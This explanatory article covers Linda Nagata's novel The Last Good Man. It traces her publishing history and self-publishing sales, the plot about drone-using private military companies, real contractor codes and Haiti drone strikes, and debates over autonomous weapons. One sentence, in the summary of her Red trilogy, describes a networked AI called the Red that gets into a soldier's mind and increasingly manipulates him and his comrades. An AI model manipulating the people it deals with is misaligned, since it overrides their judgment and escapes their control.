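# Linda Nagata's The Last Good Man and drone warfare by private contractors

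## Linda Nagata and the making of the novel

*The Last Good Man* is a near-future military thriller by the American science fiction writer Linda Nagata, who published it herself on 20 June 2017. Its heroine, True Brighton, is a 49-year-old former US Army helicopter pilot who left the service when robotic helicopters made her training obsolete. She now works for a private military company, Requisite Operations (ReqOp). According to the plot summary in Publishers Weekly's *The Last Good Man* (2017), a mission to rescue a kidnapped doctor leads her to new evidence about her soldier son Diego, who died under torture eight years earlier. She sets out to learn how he really died.

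A private military company (PMC) is a firm that sells armed services such as protection, hostage rescue or combat to governments, businesses or individuals. ReqOp is a small PMC that relies heavily on drones, which are uncrewed aircraft or other vehicles steered by a remote operator or their own software. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In *SPARK OF LIFE* (2017), a guest post on the fantasy writer Marie Brennan's blog, Nagata explained that the novel began with the idea of a company of "white hat" mercenaries who choose their clients carefully and whose robotic weapons let a handful of people fight like a much larger force.

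### Prizes without sales

Nagata had been publishing for thirty years by then, and her history with publishers explains a good deal about this book, including why she published it herself. Her first story appeared in the magazine *Analog* in 1987, when she was 26 and at home with a new baby. Her first novel, *The Bohr Maker* (1995), about a piece of illegal nanotechnology that escapes into the slums, won the Locus Award for best first novel. Three more novels followed by 1998. None of the four sold well, as Nagata recalled in *Sci-Fi Bridge, Round 3* (2017); all of them soon went out of print, and her publisher, Bantam, didn't want any more books from her.

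A second publisher, Tor, took her on, and her novella "Goddesses" won a Nebula, the award voted on by members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America (SFWA), but this made little difference to her career. By about 2002 she felt like a laboratory rat pressing a lever for rewards that came too seldom, and she quit writing. She took a job coding websites for a local internet provider in Hawaii at $10 an hour. She remembered feeling relieved on the drive to her first day because her husband would no longer be supporting the household alone. She stayed for several years and moved up to programming before the company laid her off during the recession.

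That happened just as ebooks were making it practical for authors to sell to readers without a publisher, and Nagata now knew how to build the files. By spring 2011 she had reissued most of her old books under her own imprint, Mythic Island Press, and was writing again. She wrote two fantasy novels, then *The Red: First Light* (2013), her first science fiction novel in ten years. She never offered it to a publisher. In the interview *Mission Complete*, with the critic Andrew Liptak, she admitted to a chip on her shoulder about traditional publishers and said she had no patience left for them.

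In February 2014 the book reached the Nebula shortlist for best novel. SFWA's *Linda Nagata*, its record of her nominations, lists Mythic Island Press as the publisher. The book was probably the first self-published novel to make that shortlist. Liptak presented this to her as fact, but Nagata wrote in *2013 Nebula Nominee* (2014) that she had not researched it and was repeating the consensus on Twitter. Her agent then persuaded her to seek a traditional contract. Saga Press, an imprint of Simon & Schuster, reissued the book almost unchanged and in 2015 published two sequels, *The Trials* and *Going Dark*.

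The three books make up the Red trilogy. They follow James Shelley, a US Army lieutenant in a high-tech infantry unit, through a near future in which defence contractors and other very rich people control the American government and profit from endless small wars. An AI called the Red, spread across the world's computer networks, gets into Shelley's mind and increasingly manipulates him and his fellow soldiers.

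The contract came with an option for a television series and looked like the breakthrough, but once again the books were well reviewed and did not sell well. At the end of 2018, Nagata reported in *Writing Goals for 2018* that she had never received a royalty cheque for the trilogy. Publishers pay royalties only after a book has earned back the author's advance, so the three books had still not done that three years after the last one came out.

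### A heroine "in defiance of all marketing wisdom"

Nagata told Liptak that after finishing the trilogy, it seemed logical to try at least one more military novel, a stand-alone set in a different world. She was most interested in the range between existing technology and what might arrive within a few years. The new book keeps the trilogy's detailed, technologically enhanced combat. The critic Russell Letson wrote in *Russell Letson Reviews The Last Good Man by Linda Nagata* (2017) that the main difference is its emphasis, which is less on soldiers' shifting loyalties and more on how advancing machines change combat and people's part in it.

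In an April 2017 interview, Schneider's *10 Questions with Nebula Award Winner @LindaNagata*, Nagata said that before she had a story, she had settled on a private military company and on a protagonist who was a middle-aged woman, a mother and a warrior, "in defiance of all marketing wisdom".

Nagata made the lead of *The Last Good Man* a middle-aged woman partly out of stubbornness, by her own account. She told the online magazine The Big Thrill that for a couple of years she had been hearing people remark how rarely such women lead science fiction novels. She had already written one high-tech action novel with a mature woman in the lead, and this seemed a good moment to write another, although she expected it to be hard to sell. The plot also called for an older woman, since a 25-year-old soldier could have carried the action scenes but could not have had a grown son who died in uniform.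 Mothers appear in much of Nagata's fiction but hardly at all in the Red trilogy, where the parent who matters is Shelley's father. In a Mother's Day post on her blog, she described *The Last Good Man* as the book in which motherhood returns as an emotional force.

Nagata expressed the same view in public when the book came out. During launch week she wrote guest posts for Whatever and Terribleminds, the blogs of the better-known novelists John Scalzi and Chuck Wendig. Her page *Audiobook of The Last Good Man is here!* (2017) describes the Scalzi piece as being about the "not-exactly-market-savvy Big Idea" behind the novel. The Wendig piece listed five things she had learned while writing it.

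Nagata struggled with the novel at first. She spent months revising a synopsis, then wrote more than 30,000 words that seemed flat to her, though she couldn't tell why. The problem turned out to be the tense. She had been writing in the third person and past tense ("True looked up"). Close to despair, she happened to read another writer's novel in the third person and present tense ("True looks up"), tried it, and liked the energy. The trilogy had also been in the present tense, but Shelley narrated it in the first person. From then on, Nagata wrote new pages in the present tense during the day and converted the old ones in the evening, adding detail as she went.

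Nagata had hoped to write a short thriller that stayed with one character's viewpoint, but as she got further in, she decided the story needed to be more complex. *The Last Good Man* became her longest novel to that date, at 464 pages in paperback.

### Why she published it herself

Nagata announced the book on New Year's Day 2017. When a reader commented that Saga might pick this one up as well, she replied in *Early Warning* (2017) that "Saga isn't looking for this kind of cross-genre novel" and that there was too much doubt about how to market it. In the same thread, she called the book technically science fiction because it is set a few years in the future, but said it reads more like a mainstream novel.

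The account is hers alone, and it does not make clear whether Saga read the manuscript or turned down the idea. A later remark suggests that the refusal extended beyond one imprint. In May she wrote that either New York publishers were right that her work could not earn a reasonable return, or they had made a big mistake in giving her "the opportunity" to publish this novel on her own. Her agent was still involved and supplied the last line of the cover description. The decision differed from the one she made in 2013, when she refused to approach publishers with *The Red: First Light*. She published *The Last Good Man* herself despite having an agent, a Nebula nomination and a trilogy from a major house.

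Nagata ran into this marketing problem herself with the cover. She told the artist, Philippe McNally, that she wanted a minimal design, but that it had to suggest a machine or buyers would not recognise the book as science fiction.

### Preorders, costs and sales

Nagata treated the book as a test of whether she could go on. When she returned to writing, she gave herself two years to make something happen, then extended the deadline to five years and later to six. In *Building the Cover* (2017), she wrote that by April 2017 she was in the seventh year, and that a good month for *Limit of Vision*, one of her older novels, meant selling five copies. A friend had once advised her to keep up "the illusion of momentum", the appearance of a steadily improving career. In her first *Tracking Preorders* post, on 12 May 2017, she said she would stop pretending and share facts instead. She set a goal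 of 500 preorders before publication and posted the count every week.

| Date (2017) | Total preorders | Added since last count | Events that Nagata noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | 31 | – | Links announced on social media |
| 12 May | 84 | 53 | Email to more than 1,800 newsletter subscribers |
| 19 May | 164 | 80 | A blogger's review; probably a mention in Amazon's emails |
| 26 May | 225 | 61 | Review on the Barnes & Noble blog |
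| 2 June | 285 | 60 | Email to 525 new subscribers; summer lists at Kirkus and The Verge |
| 9 June | 377 | 92 | First print orders appear (36) |
| 16 June | 542 | 165 | Print orders reach 153 |

She met the goal with four days to spare, thanks to the paperback. Of the 165 orders that arrived in the last week, 117 were for print and 48 for the ebook. Some of the print orders may have been placed earlier, because the shops were slow to report them. No single event in the right-hand column had much effect on sales. The email to 1,800 people coincided with 53 sales, though most of those subscribers were new to her work and only 39 per cent of the emails registered as opened.

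Print orders also earned her the least. In her *Tracking Preorders* post of 16 June 2017, Nagata estimated her earnings from the preorders. The ebook cost $7.99, and on most sales she kept 70 per cent of that less a few pennies, or about $5.55. The paperback cost $18, but she received only about $2 because printing each copy to order is expensive. She put the total at $2,415, slightly less than the $2,465 or so that 389 ebooks at $5.55 and 153 paperbacks at $2 would bring in. She expected around $2,175 from the ebooks, which leaves $240 for print, so she was probably counting on a little under $2 a paperback. All of these figures are estimates and assume that no one cancelled an order. With either total, paperbacks made up more than a quarter of the copies but only about a tenth of the income.

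The next day, Nagata listed $3,627 in costs in *The Business of Writing* (2017), covering editing, copyediting, cover art, software, setup fees for the print edition, advertising and postage. She noted that the true figure was a bit higher. For *The Red: First Light*, she had used one round of paid editing, a free copyedit and a cover by her daughter, but this time she wanted a book that could match any from a New York publisher. Preorders left her about $1,200 short of recovering her spending, so she needed to sell roughly 220 more ebooks. She put no price on her own time, the largest expense, which one post gives as most of a year and another as more than a year.

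Sales held up for a few days after publication but by 29 June were "dropping off alarmingly", as they had with *The Red: First Light*. On 14 August, in *Spoonbenders by Daryl Gregory* (2017), Nagata wrote that the novel had sold better than any other book she had published independently, but not yet well enough to call it a success. Many of its sales seem to have depended on her own promotion. She eased off promotion in September and had nearly stopped by October. In late November, in *The Days Are Flashing Past So Quickly* (2017), she reported that sales of both this novel and her other books had fallen sharply over two or three weeks.

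In December 2018, eighteen months after the book went on sale, Nagata wrote that it had done "pretty well by my standards", though not by those of successful writers. She gave no sales figure. The closest comparison comes from 2023, when she described in *Selling Books* how she had cut the price of a different novel, *Edges*, to $2.99. It sold 226 copies in about two weeks, and she was not unhappy with that. *The Last Good Man* had received more than twice as many preorders, most of them for an ebook priced at $7.99.

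## The plot and the private military company

In the opening chapter, "The Business of War", Yusri Atwan, who owns a small company in Seattle that makes chemical sensors, comes to ReqOp's offices south of the city because gangsters have held his daughter Fatima for four months. Fatima, a young doctor, had signed up for a year of charity work overseas. When the gang attacked, her six guards died within minutes. The gang's leader, Hussam El-Hashem, calls himself a holy warrior but lives on protection money and ransoms. A freed Italian hostage has told Atwan that El-Hashem beats and rapes Fatima. The State Department, Atwan's congressional representative and his senator have all failed to help. Atwan offers ReqOp $600,000, all he has, and says the US and Iraqi governments will pay a further $2 million for El-Hashem.

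The rescue fills roughly the first 150 pages, according to Justus, a reader on Goodreads. ReqOp traces El-Hashem in 48 hours to the Tigris-Euphrates Zone, a lawless stretch of what used to be Iraq and Syria. The company spies on phones and computers, sends tiny drones into the hideout, and then sends in a team under True's command. The team frees Fatima and three other hostages. One of the three is a journalist who, according to a reviewer at Worlds Without End, prompts True to investigate the book's central mystery.

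The escape nearly fails when uncrewed jets armed with missiles appear. ReqOp brings one down and finds on it the insignia of Rogue Lightning, a secret army unit. Lincoln Han, ReqOp's chief executive, and True's son Diego had both served in the unit. The jets belong to another PMC, which the kidnappers had hired for protection. Its leader is an American who goes by "Jon Helm" and has Diego's name tattooed on his arm.

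Militants had captured Diego on a mission, crucified him and burned him alive while millions watched online. Sharon Browning's LitStack review, *The Last Good Man* (2017), puts his death in Iraq, but several readers on NetGalley and Goodreads correctly put it in Burma, now Myanmar. Mark Watkins, another Goodreads reviewer, quotes a passage that supports them, in which Diego's helicopter hovers in heavy rain above bamboo and regrown jungle.

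True has believed ever since that everyone involved died, either in the fighting or when Chinese cruise missiles destroyed the village where Diego was killed. But Helm seems to be Shaw Walker, the officer who commanded the mission, and True wants to know why Walker never came home.

At this point True and Lincoln fall out. Publishers Weekly reports that both want the truth but differ over how to bring the culprits to justice. One NetGalley reader writes that Lincoln has to face a decision he once made for the good of the unit, and Browning reports that people True trusted helped to cover up how her son died. Neither reviewer connects the two points, but they seem related.

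The rescue also has consequences at home. Within days, a Middle Eastern terrorist group kills an American in the United States with a car bomb. Drones then attack ReqOp's headquarters and destroy so much equipment that the company nearly goes bankrupt and has to rely on its training contracts.

True goes to Morocco alone to find Helm, who tells her about the mission. Justus complains that True learns nothing she didn't already know, and quotes her bitter verdict, "Nothing has changed." This seems to conflict with the cover-up Browning describes, but both accounts can be right if True learns how the mission went wrong and who hid it, since neither discovery changes her son's death. Three groups then converge on Helm for the final battle. Reviewers avoid revealing who survives.

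### How ReqOp takes a job

Almost anyone can ask for ReqOp's help, but the company investigates clients before it accepts them. Atwan agrees to background checks without knowing what they involve, and drives away with a hidden camera and tracking device on his windscreen. True's first task is to find out whether the State Department is already planning a rescue, because ReqOp doesn't want to spend money on a mission the government is about to carry out. Lincoln wants a decision within three days.

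ReqOp's American licence lets it work with the federal government but requires it to follow federal policy, which rules out ransoms because they encourage more kidnapping. Lincoln explains this to Atwan in a scene that Nagata (2017) also posted in *My Science Fiction Moms*. ReqOp can fly into another country and kill a hostage's captors, but it can't help her father pay a ransom like the one that brought the Italian hostage home.

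Lincoln offers Atwan generous terms. ReqOp will pay for the initial investigation, which True expects to cost at least $10,000, and will bill Atwan $200,000 only if the mission looks feasible. Lincoln wants Atwan to pay something so that he doesn't feel like a charity case. The bounty is worth ten times the fee, but Lincoln calls it a bonus and says that Fatima is the goal. He says he can afford these terms because the company makes so much from "the business of war".

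The company's income from other people's wars helps pay for Fatima's rescue. Finn (2019), in a review of *The Last Good Man*, calls private military companies "a scourge on the earth" but credits Nagata with raising the problem that they profit from war and have no incentive to bring peace.

The finances look shakier than Lincoln suggests. He started the company with a $500,000 loan for veterans, and four years later it is worth $25 million. Justus points out that three of its drones alone are supposed to be worth $40 million. If so, losing one drone would cost about six times what the fee and the bounty bring in together. Armed rescues are a sideline for ReqOp, which earns its steady income from training soldiers and police and also sells security. One NetGalley reviewer adds that it occasionally carries out missions that the US government would find politically awkward to support openly,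 which makes the company less independent, and perhaps less ethical, than Nagata's phrase "white hat" suggests.

Lincoln holds himself personally responsible for the result. He founded ReqOp after missions that troubled his conscience, and he tries to run it on the principle that people with the power to help have a duty to do so as well as they can, which he calls "right action." "What you do, you own," he tells himself. In the reviewers' accounts, though, no court or regulator examines the raid. ReqOp suffers when its enemies retaliate, and so do bystanders near the car bomb.

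### Lincoln's defence of hired force

Letson describes a legally binding code of conduct for private military companies in the novel, which sets out who may do what, to whom, where and in what circumstances. "Black hat" firms, including Helm's, ignore the code and do whatever they can get away with. Barnes & Noble's *The Last Good Man Shows Us the Future of Warfare* compares the system to the condottieri, the mercenary captains of medieval Italy, and notes that powerful states often use these companies as proxies.

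Lincoln argues that where no legitimate government exists, hiring a PMC becomes "the only realistic option", and that somebody has to do the dirty work. The Red trilogy, in marked contrast, treated defence contractors as villains. The opening chapter strongly supports his argument. El-Hashem's territory has no police, the American authorities have done nothing useful in four months, and ReqOp gets four people out alive.

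Still, this argument is limited. There may be no government where Fatima is held, but the government where her father lives licenses ReqOp and helps fund the bounty. It has evidently decided to let a private company take the risk. A bigger problem is that El-Hashem lives in the same lawless zone and can hire a PMC too. He does, and this gets him Helm's jets. The New York Journal of Books review *The Last Good Man* (2017) describes the novel's basic question as what would happen if two private contractors went to war with each other.

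Andrew Liptak argues in his review for The Verge, *The Last Good Man is a fast-paced sci-fi thriller* (2017), that the novel shows what happens when governments lose their monopoly on force, the principle that only a state may use armed force or authorise others to use it. In his reading, war then becomes a cheap way to settle disagreements and grudges. He connects the book to *The Modern Mercenary* (2014) by Sean McFate, a former US paratrooper and military contractor.

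In McFate's account, mercenaries made up the core of most armies until strong central states emerged about 400 years ago and took control of military force. That control has weakened since the 1990s, and for nearly a decade contractors made up half of the US forces in war zones, according to a passage quoted in Publishers Weekly's review of *The Modern Mercenary*. The American government has been the dominant buyer in this market, and a dominant buyer can set terms. McFate warns that private armies may turn from a mostly peaceful force into a threat once the market opens up to other buyers, according to a review on the site of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

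Nagata's two companies fit that argument closely. ReqOp obeys the no-ransom rule because it wants to keep working with Washington, while Helm has found customers who don't care what Washington thinks. This is a problem for Lincoln because his good behaviour depends on a government strong enough to withhold work from him, but his defence of PMCs applies to places without one.

In August 2017 Nagata also used her blog to recommend a sceptical article in Defense One, David A. Graham's *Are Mercenaries Really a Cheaper Way of War?* (2017), and added that the answer was almost certainly no. Graham was responding to Erik Prince, the founder of the PMC Blackwater, who wanted to hand the American war in Afghanistan to contractors under a "viceroy". Prince promised to do this for less than $10 billion a year, when the war was costing about $45 billion.

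Graham doubted the savings. The Congressional Budget Office had found in 2009 that private security costs about as much as the US military in wartime. Contractors save money in peacetime, when a government can stop paying them but still has to maintain its army. He also listed costs that a contract price can leave out, such as lawsuits, decades of medical care for injured contractors, and new wars that spill over from the old one. McFate also called Prince's plan "reckless", but he accepted that contractors are cheaper, as the Atlantic Council reported in *Erik Prince's 'Reckless' Proposal for Afghanistan*. They may disagree partly because they count different costs. ReqOp's raid is a small example of the spillover Graham described, since Atwan pays $200,000 and a bomb goes off in a country that didn't order the mission.

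Graham also worried about accountability, and he could point to Blackwater's record. On 16 September 2007 its guards opened fire in Nisour Square in Baghdad and killed 17 civilians. Rosenau (2015) recounts in *Modern Mercenaries* that the company lost a State Department contract worth $1 billion a year and that a jury convicted four of the guards in 2014. Three years later an appeals court ruled that some of the sentences were unfair because prosecutors had used a law against committing violent crimes with machine guns, which the government had required the guards to carry. President Trump pardoned all four men in December 2020.

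Blackwater and other contractors have also argued in court that they should share the military's immunity from certain lawsuits because they act in its place. Lincoln's "what you do, you own" is a stricter standard than the one real companies have asked judges to apply.

### Real codes for contractors

Two international documents come closest to the code in the novel. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross developed the Montreux Document for governments, and 17 states endorsed it in September 2008. It restates governments' existing duties under international law and recommends good practices, such as licensing the companies and investigating abuses. The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers followed in 2010 and is addressed to the companies.

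| | Code in the novel | Montreux Document | International Code of Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it addresses | PMCs | States that hire PMCs, host them or are home to them | Companies that choose to join |
| Legal force | Binding | None of its own; it restates laws that already bind states | Voluntary, unless a law or a contract requires it |
| Who enforces it | Reviewers name no enforcer | No body of its own; national governments and courts | An association in Geneva, which can suspend or expel members |

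The Geneva association has monitored its members and handled complaints since 2013, but it can't fine or prosecute anyone. Its main leverage comes from customers. The US State Department, for example, has required membership for some of its guard contracts, so a company that loses it can also lose business. Membership works much like ReqOp's licence and has the same weakness, since it doesn't constrain a company whose customers don't require it.

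The International Code is also a poor fit for ReqOp's work. It is written for guards, and it limits firearms to self-defence, the defence of others, and the prevention of especially serious crimes that threaten life. Those limits might allow a raid to free hostages, but they would not allow killing El-Hashem for a bounty.

### Erik Prince's company in Haiti

The clearest recent case of a PMC involved in drone warfare is in Haiti, and Erik Prince is again behind it. Gangs control about 90 per cent of the capital, Port-au-Prince. In 2025 the government created a task force to fight them that operates outside the normal oversight of the national police. Prince's new company, Vectus Global, sent nearly 200 people to support it under a one-year contract, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*. Since March 2025 Haitian forces, with the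 company's support, have attacked gangs with small four-rotor drones that carry explosives, often in crowded neighbourhoods.

Human Rights Watch reported on 10 March 2026 that the drones had killed 1,243 people and injured 738 by 21 January. Sixty of the dead were civilians, 43 adults and 17 children, according to Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes including 60 civilians* (2026). The number of operations rose from 29 between August and October 2025 to 57 between November and 21 January, according to NewsOne's *Why is Haiti using explosive drones against gangs* (2026). The average operation killed almost nine people, and the deadliest killed 57.

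On 20 September 2025 a drone exploded near a sports complex in the Simon Pelé district, where a gang was handing out presents to children. It killed ten people who did not belong to the gang, including nine children aged 3 to 12.

Newer figures are harder to compare. In October 2026 CNN reported more than 2,000 drone strikes since the task force began, according to Isenberg's summary of *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs* (2026). Human Rights Watch instead counted operations, about 140 up to January, and one operation may involve several strikes. On 2 December Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026) reported claims by victims' relatives and gang members that the campaign had killed hundreds of civilians. Gang members have an obvious interest in a high number, but the Human Rights Watch count stopped more than ten months earlier,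 and any total depends on who is classed as a gang member.

CounterVortex's *New international 'Gang Suppression Force' for Haiti* cites a UN report that counted at least 5,519 deaths between 1 March 2025 and 15 January 2026. Operations by security forces, with and without drones, accounted for 3,497 of them, or nearly two thirds.

It is still unclear who, if anyone, will answer for the civilian deaths. The UN's human rights chief said in October 2025 that the strikes were disproportionate and probably unlawful. By February 2026, the UN office in Haiti had seen no sign of an investigation into the deaths. Amnesty International, in *Haiti: Drone attacks raise serious human rights concerns*, asked the authorities to clarify who is operating the drones and under what legal framework.

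Vectus would be hard to place in Nagata's contrast between companies that follow the rules and companies that flout them. The State Department licensed it to export its services to Haiti, as an American diplomat told a Senate committee in February 2026, according to a Reuters report quoted by Praise Baltimore. *Over 1200 killed in drone strikes in Haiti* (Peoples Dispatch, 2026) adds that Haiti's prime minister permitted the company to operate there. Vectus thus has an American licence, like ReqOp in the novel, and a government's permission to work in the country where it fights. But neither protected children in Simon Pelé from the kind of strikes that Vectus supports.

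Lincoln would recognise the argument for hiring Vectus. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the contractors' work as legally questionable, but also as an effort to stop armed gangs from taking over the capital completely. But Haiti has a government, though a weak one, and that government is the customer. The fighting is also far more one-sided than the air battle over El-Hashem's hideout. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that the gangs were making significant use of drones.

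## The drones and the decision to kill

ReqOp can take on an armed gang with a handful of people because robots do much of the work. In *More Fine Reading*, Carver describes combat in the novel as automated machines taking most of the shots while humans do "the bleeding and dying". It is less clear how involved a person is in each shot.

Military analysts describe a person's role in the decision to kill by their place in the "loop" that runs from finding a target to attacking it. Someone in the loop must approve each attack. Someone on the loop can only watch the attack and stop it, and someone out of the loop has no part in it once the weapon is switched on. True lost her army career to helicopters that fly themselves, and Publishers Weekly calls the helicopters in the book autonomous, but the terms apply only to firing, and an aircraft that flies itself may still need a person to approve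 each shot. Reviewers rarely mention who approves an attack, so placing most of Nagata's machines in these categories takes some inference.

### Spies, gunships and swarms

ReqOp's smallest machines imitate animals. NetGalley readers list robotic birds and insects, beetle-like cameras and surveillance drones that mimic worms. People decide where to send these devices and how to respond to the pictures that come back, while software presumably controls most of their movement. The loop doesn't strictly apply to cameras, since they don't attack anyone. But people approve attacks based on what cameras show them, so software influences those decisions if it selects which images reach a commander.

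Some of the small machines can also kill. One NetGalley reader mentions "roaches" that carry explosives, and Liptak mentions venomous drones. True has her own "origami army" of insect-like robots. A venomous drone has to reach one particular person, and the reviewers don't say how it finds that person. True is in the loop if she confirms the target before each sting, but the drone is an autonomous weapon if she loads a photograph and lets it search.

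The larger aircraft include jets with missiles and small helicopters with rifles. The same readers describe virtual reality headsets, gloves that control devices by hand movement, and automated gun sights. This equipment suggests that for at least some weapons, a person picks the target and software aims the weapon, which would keep the person in the loop. Nothing comparable is known about Jon Helm's jets, and no reviewer reports whether anyone had to approve their attacks.

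Liptak also describes AI-controlled drones fighting one another over Iraq. People must have decided to launch them, but the fighting seems to be left to software. A side that needed a person to approve every shot would probably lose to one that didn't, so people are likely to be on the loop at most. A Spanish-language reader on NetGalley wanted the novel to address whether a human should always give the go-ahead, even though this slows the machines down, or should leave the whole decision to the algorithm. The reader complained that Nagata only touches on the question.

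The clearest candidates for weapons with nobody in or on the loop are the swarms of killer robots that Liptak says secret government programmes are testing in Asia. Letson describes autonomous machines that their controllers can "set loose", which suggests that people choose when and where to release a swarm, and software finds and attacks the targets. A controller who could call a swarm back would be on the loop, but neither reviewer mentions whether this is possible.

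Letson adds that such machines act "without fear or hesitation or subtlety of judgment". Their fearlessness mostly benefits the owner, while the danger from their lack of judgment falls mostly on people near the target. The lack of hesitation is harder to assess, because hesitating can get a soldier killed but also gives the soldier time to notice that what looked like a rifle is a shovel.

### True's three futures

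In a passage Letson quotes, True imagines where this might lead. Programmers could set up battles between machine armies "without immediate oversight", with no soldiers present but civilians still in the area. A "narcissistic leader" could send machines to invade a weaker country without any risk of grieving parents at home. Or anyone with enough money could hire a PMC that fights with robots.

Even a battle without soldiers endangers residents, because armies fight over places where people live. Removing the soldiers also means the important decisions are made earlier, since a programmer has to settle in advance what counts as a target without knowing who will be walking down the street.

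If there really are no soldiers on the field, everyone there is a civilian, and the programmers need only one rule, never to fire at a person. Machines could follow that rule more easily than they could tell a fighter from a farmer, but it wouldn't protect anyone from stray missiles or falling wreckage. The field probably wouldn't stay free of soldiers either, because machine armies need people to launch, repair and direct them, and an enemy gains a lot by killing those people. In Ukraine, both sides hunt drone operators, many of whom work from houses and cellars. True's picture of a battlefield without soldiers is therefore less likely than Carver's, in which machines do the shooting and people still die.

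Her fear about the invasion depends on the claim that leaders start fewer wars when they have to answer for dead soldiers. Some evidence supports this. In June 2011 the US State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, told the Senate that American operations in Libya, which included drone strikes, were not the kind of "hostilities" that required Congress's approval. One of his reasons was that American forces faced little danger of casualties.

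But the restraint works badly on the sort of leader True has in mind. Russia has lost more than a hundred thousand soldiers in Ukraine, and this did not make Vladimir Putin withdraw. Machines can also help the weaker country, as they have helped Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia. And Nagata's plot, in which ReqOp's raid leads to a deadly car bomb in the United States, casts doubt on the idea that a robotic war leaves no one grieving at home. One NetGalley reader quotes a line, apparently from the novel, that allows for this grief by describing the sacrifice in such a war as "pushed out of sight". The risk remains, but the machines may move it from soldiers who volunteered to civilians.

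A robotic force for hire matters more for the fighters it replaces than for its software. A conventional private army has to recruit people willing to fight, and unlike robots, they can refuse an order, quit or talk to a journalist. A rich customer with robots needs the loyalty of a few technicians instead of several hundred fighters, which makes the loss of the state's monopoly on force much harder to reverse.

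Drones far cheaper than ReqOp's, three of which are supposed to be worth $40 million, can also be dangerous. Small explosive drones cost a few hundred dollars each in Ukraine, and a similar type has killed more than a thousand people in Haiti, where the customer is a government. Of the three futures, this one needs the least new technology, because a buyer can use cheap pilots and cheap drones instead of waiting for autonomous weapons.

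### Would a machine have been better than Diego?

Diego's death looks like a strong reason to send machines instead of soldiers. If the militants in Burma had captured a robot, they could have smashed or sold it, but they could not have made it suffer, and few people would have watched online. This argument is an interpretation, and none of the reviewers makes it in this form, though one NetGalley reader says that the purpose of AI in the book is to spare soldiers' lives and that this turns out to be less simple than it sounds.

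True has lost a child to war and works with military robots every day, so she is well placed to make the case for machines. Yet she worries about wars that create no grieving parents, which suggests she believes that grief like hers has some public use. By making True a bereaved mother, Nagata can express a thought that few people could say to one.

The rest of the Burma episode also weakens the case. Cruise missiles later destroyed the village where Diego died. Whoever fired them risked no one on their own side, but that didn't protect the villagers. Diego's death is a reason for his own side to send a machine, but it isn't evidence that the machine would treat the people it met any better than he did. Some missions also need people. ReqOp's robots could find Fatima, but a team had to go in and bring her out.

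### Arkin, Sparrow and the laws of war

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines could treat people better than human soldiers do. MacIver, in *Guest Post*, says Arkin has argued for some time that the moral challenges of building robot warriors need discussion. The laws of war require fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and not to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Arkin starts from how often people break these rules. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted to mistreating them.

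Fear, anger and revenge cause many of these failures, and a robot has none of them. It also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire and move closer when a soldier would shoot to be safe. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks every attack against a set of rules and blocks any attack that breaks one. He thinks a robot only has to do better than human soldiers.

In *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation*, the philosopher MacIntosh (2014) goes considerably further, defending the automation of war and of the writing and enforcement of law. MacIntosh argues that designers can build machines without certain human biases and failings.

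Arkin's argument depends on what a robot can perceive. A rule against shooting people who surrender is useless if the robot can't recognise surrender, and a frightened villager and a fighter who is giving up may look much the same to a camera. Arkin accepted this and supported a moratorium on such weapons until researchers could show that the weapons outperform soldiers. His claim is therefore about what machines might do one day, and is not a defence of the weapons already on sale.

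True's story is a good test of the argument about revenge. She reflects, "There are millions of people I could hate," and spends much of the book hunting the man who commanded her son's last mission. A robot would feel no hatred, but it would still go where she sent it, and if it carried out a vengeful order it would be no better than a vengeful soldier. The governor would help only if it could refuse its owner, and Helm, who ignores the code for PMCs, would have no reason to install one.

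The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a different objection in *Killer Robots* (2007), arguing that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. With a truly autonomous weapon, there may be no such person. Suppose a robot kills soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the robot could make mistakes, and if it learns from experience, they couldn't have predicted what it would do. The commander ordered the mission but didn't choose the victims. Blaming the robot makes no sense because nobody can punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong. He compared them to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but can't take full responsibility for what they do.

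A commander who releases a weapon known to be unpredictable seems responsible for taking that risk, just as an artillery officer is responsible for firing into a town. The commander's responsibility is less clear when a machine has behaved reliably for years and then does something nobody foresaw, which is the case Sparrow cares about. His argument is therefore strongest against weapons that learn and roam widely, and weak against a simple system that shoots down incoming missiles over a base. A writer for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, asked whether reliance on AI makes soldiers and their commanders more or less responsible for what happens, but left the question open.

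ReqOp's answer is Lincoln's motto, "What you do, you own." The company also has its own programmers, who are building new combat AIs, so two of the parties who might blame each other in Sparrow's example work for the same man. This makes it easier for Lincoln to accept the blame for everything than it would be for the head of a company that bought its software elsewhere. But the motto is only a promise, and if a ReqOp drone killed the wrong people, the victims' families would need a court that could hold him to it.

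### What Nagata has said

Nagata has been more cautious about these weapons than her heroine. When the book came out, she told The Big Thrill that new technology is often "a two-edged sword" and that armed robots were about to change "the balance of both risk and power in warfare". She described the novel as a set of scenarios and did not call for a ban or any other policy. In *5 Questions for Linda Nagata*, a later interview with Browning, she said that the novel grew out of "an interest in autonomous weapons" and how they could change conflict, and that True came later, as a way to make a military thriller different. In 2017 she had said that the starting point was the idea of "white hat" mercenaries. The two accounts are compatible, since the robots let such a small company fight.

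Nagata's launch-week guest post for Terribleminds gives no opinion on weapons, and her blog's one-line description of her piece for Whatever doesn't mention them. Two months later, she pointed readers curious about the ethics to an article by Andrew Apostolou, "Get Ready for the Silicon Military".

Nagata's short story "Codename: Delphi", which grew out of *The Red: First Light*, follows Karin, a contractor who works in something like a call centre and guides several squads of soldiers through combat on the other side of the world. She watches their surroundings, looks things up and warns them of danger. In a 2014 interview for Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight*, Nagata stressed that Karin is an adviser, while the soldier makes the decisions and takes the physical risk. A drone pilot controls what happens without being in any danger, which Nagata called "an altogether different situation".

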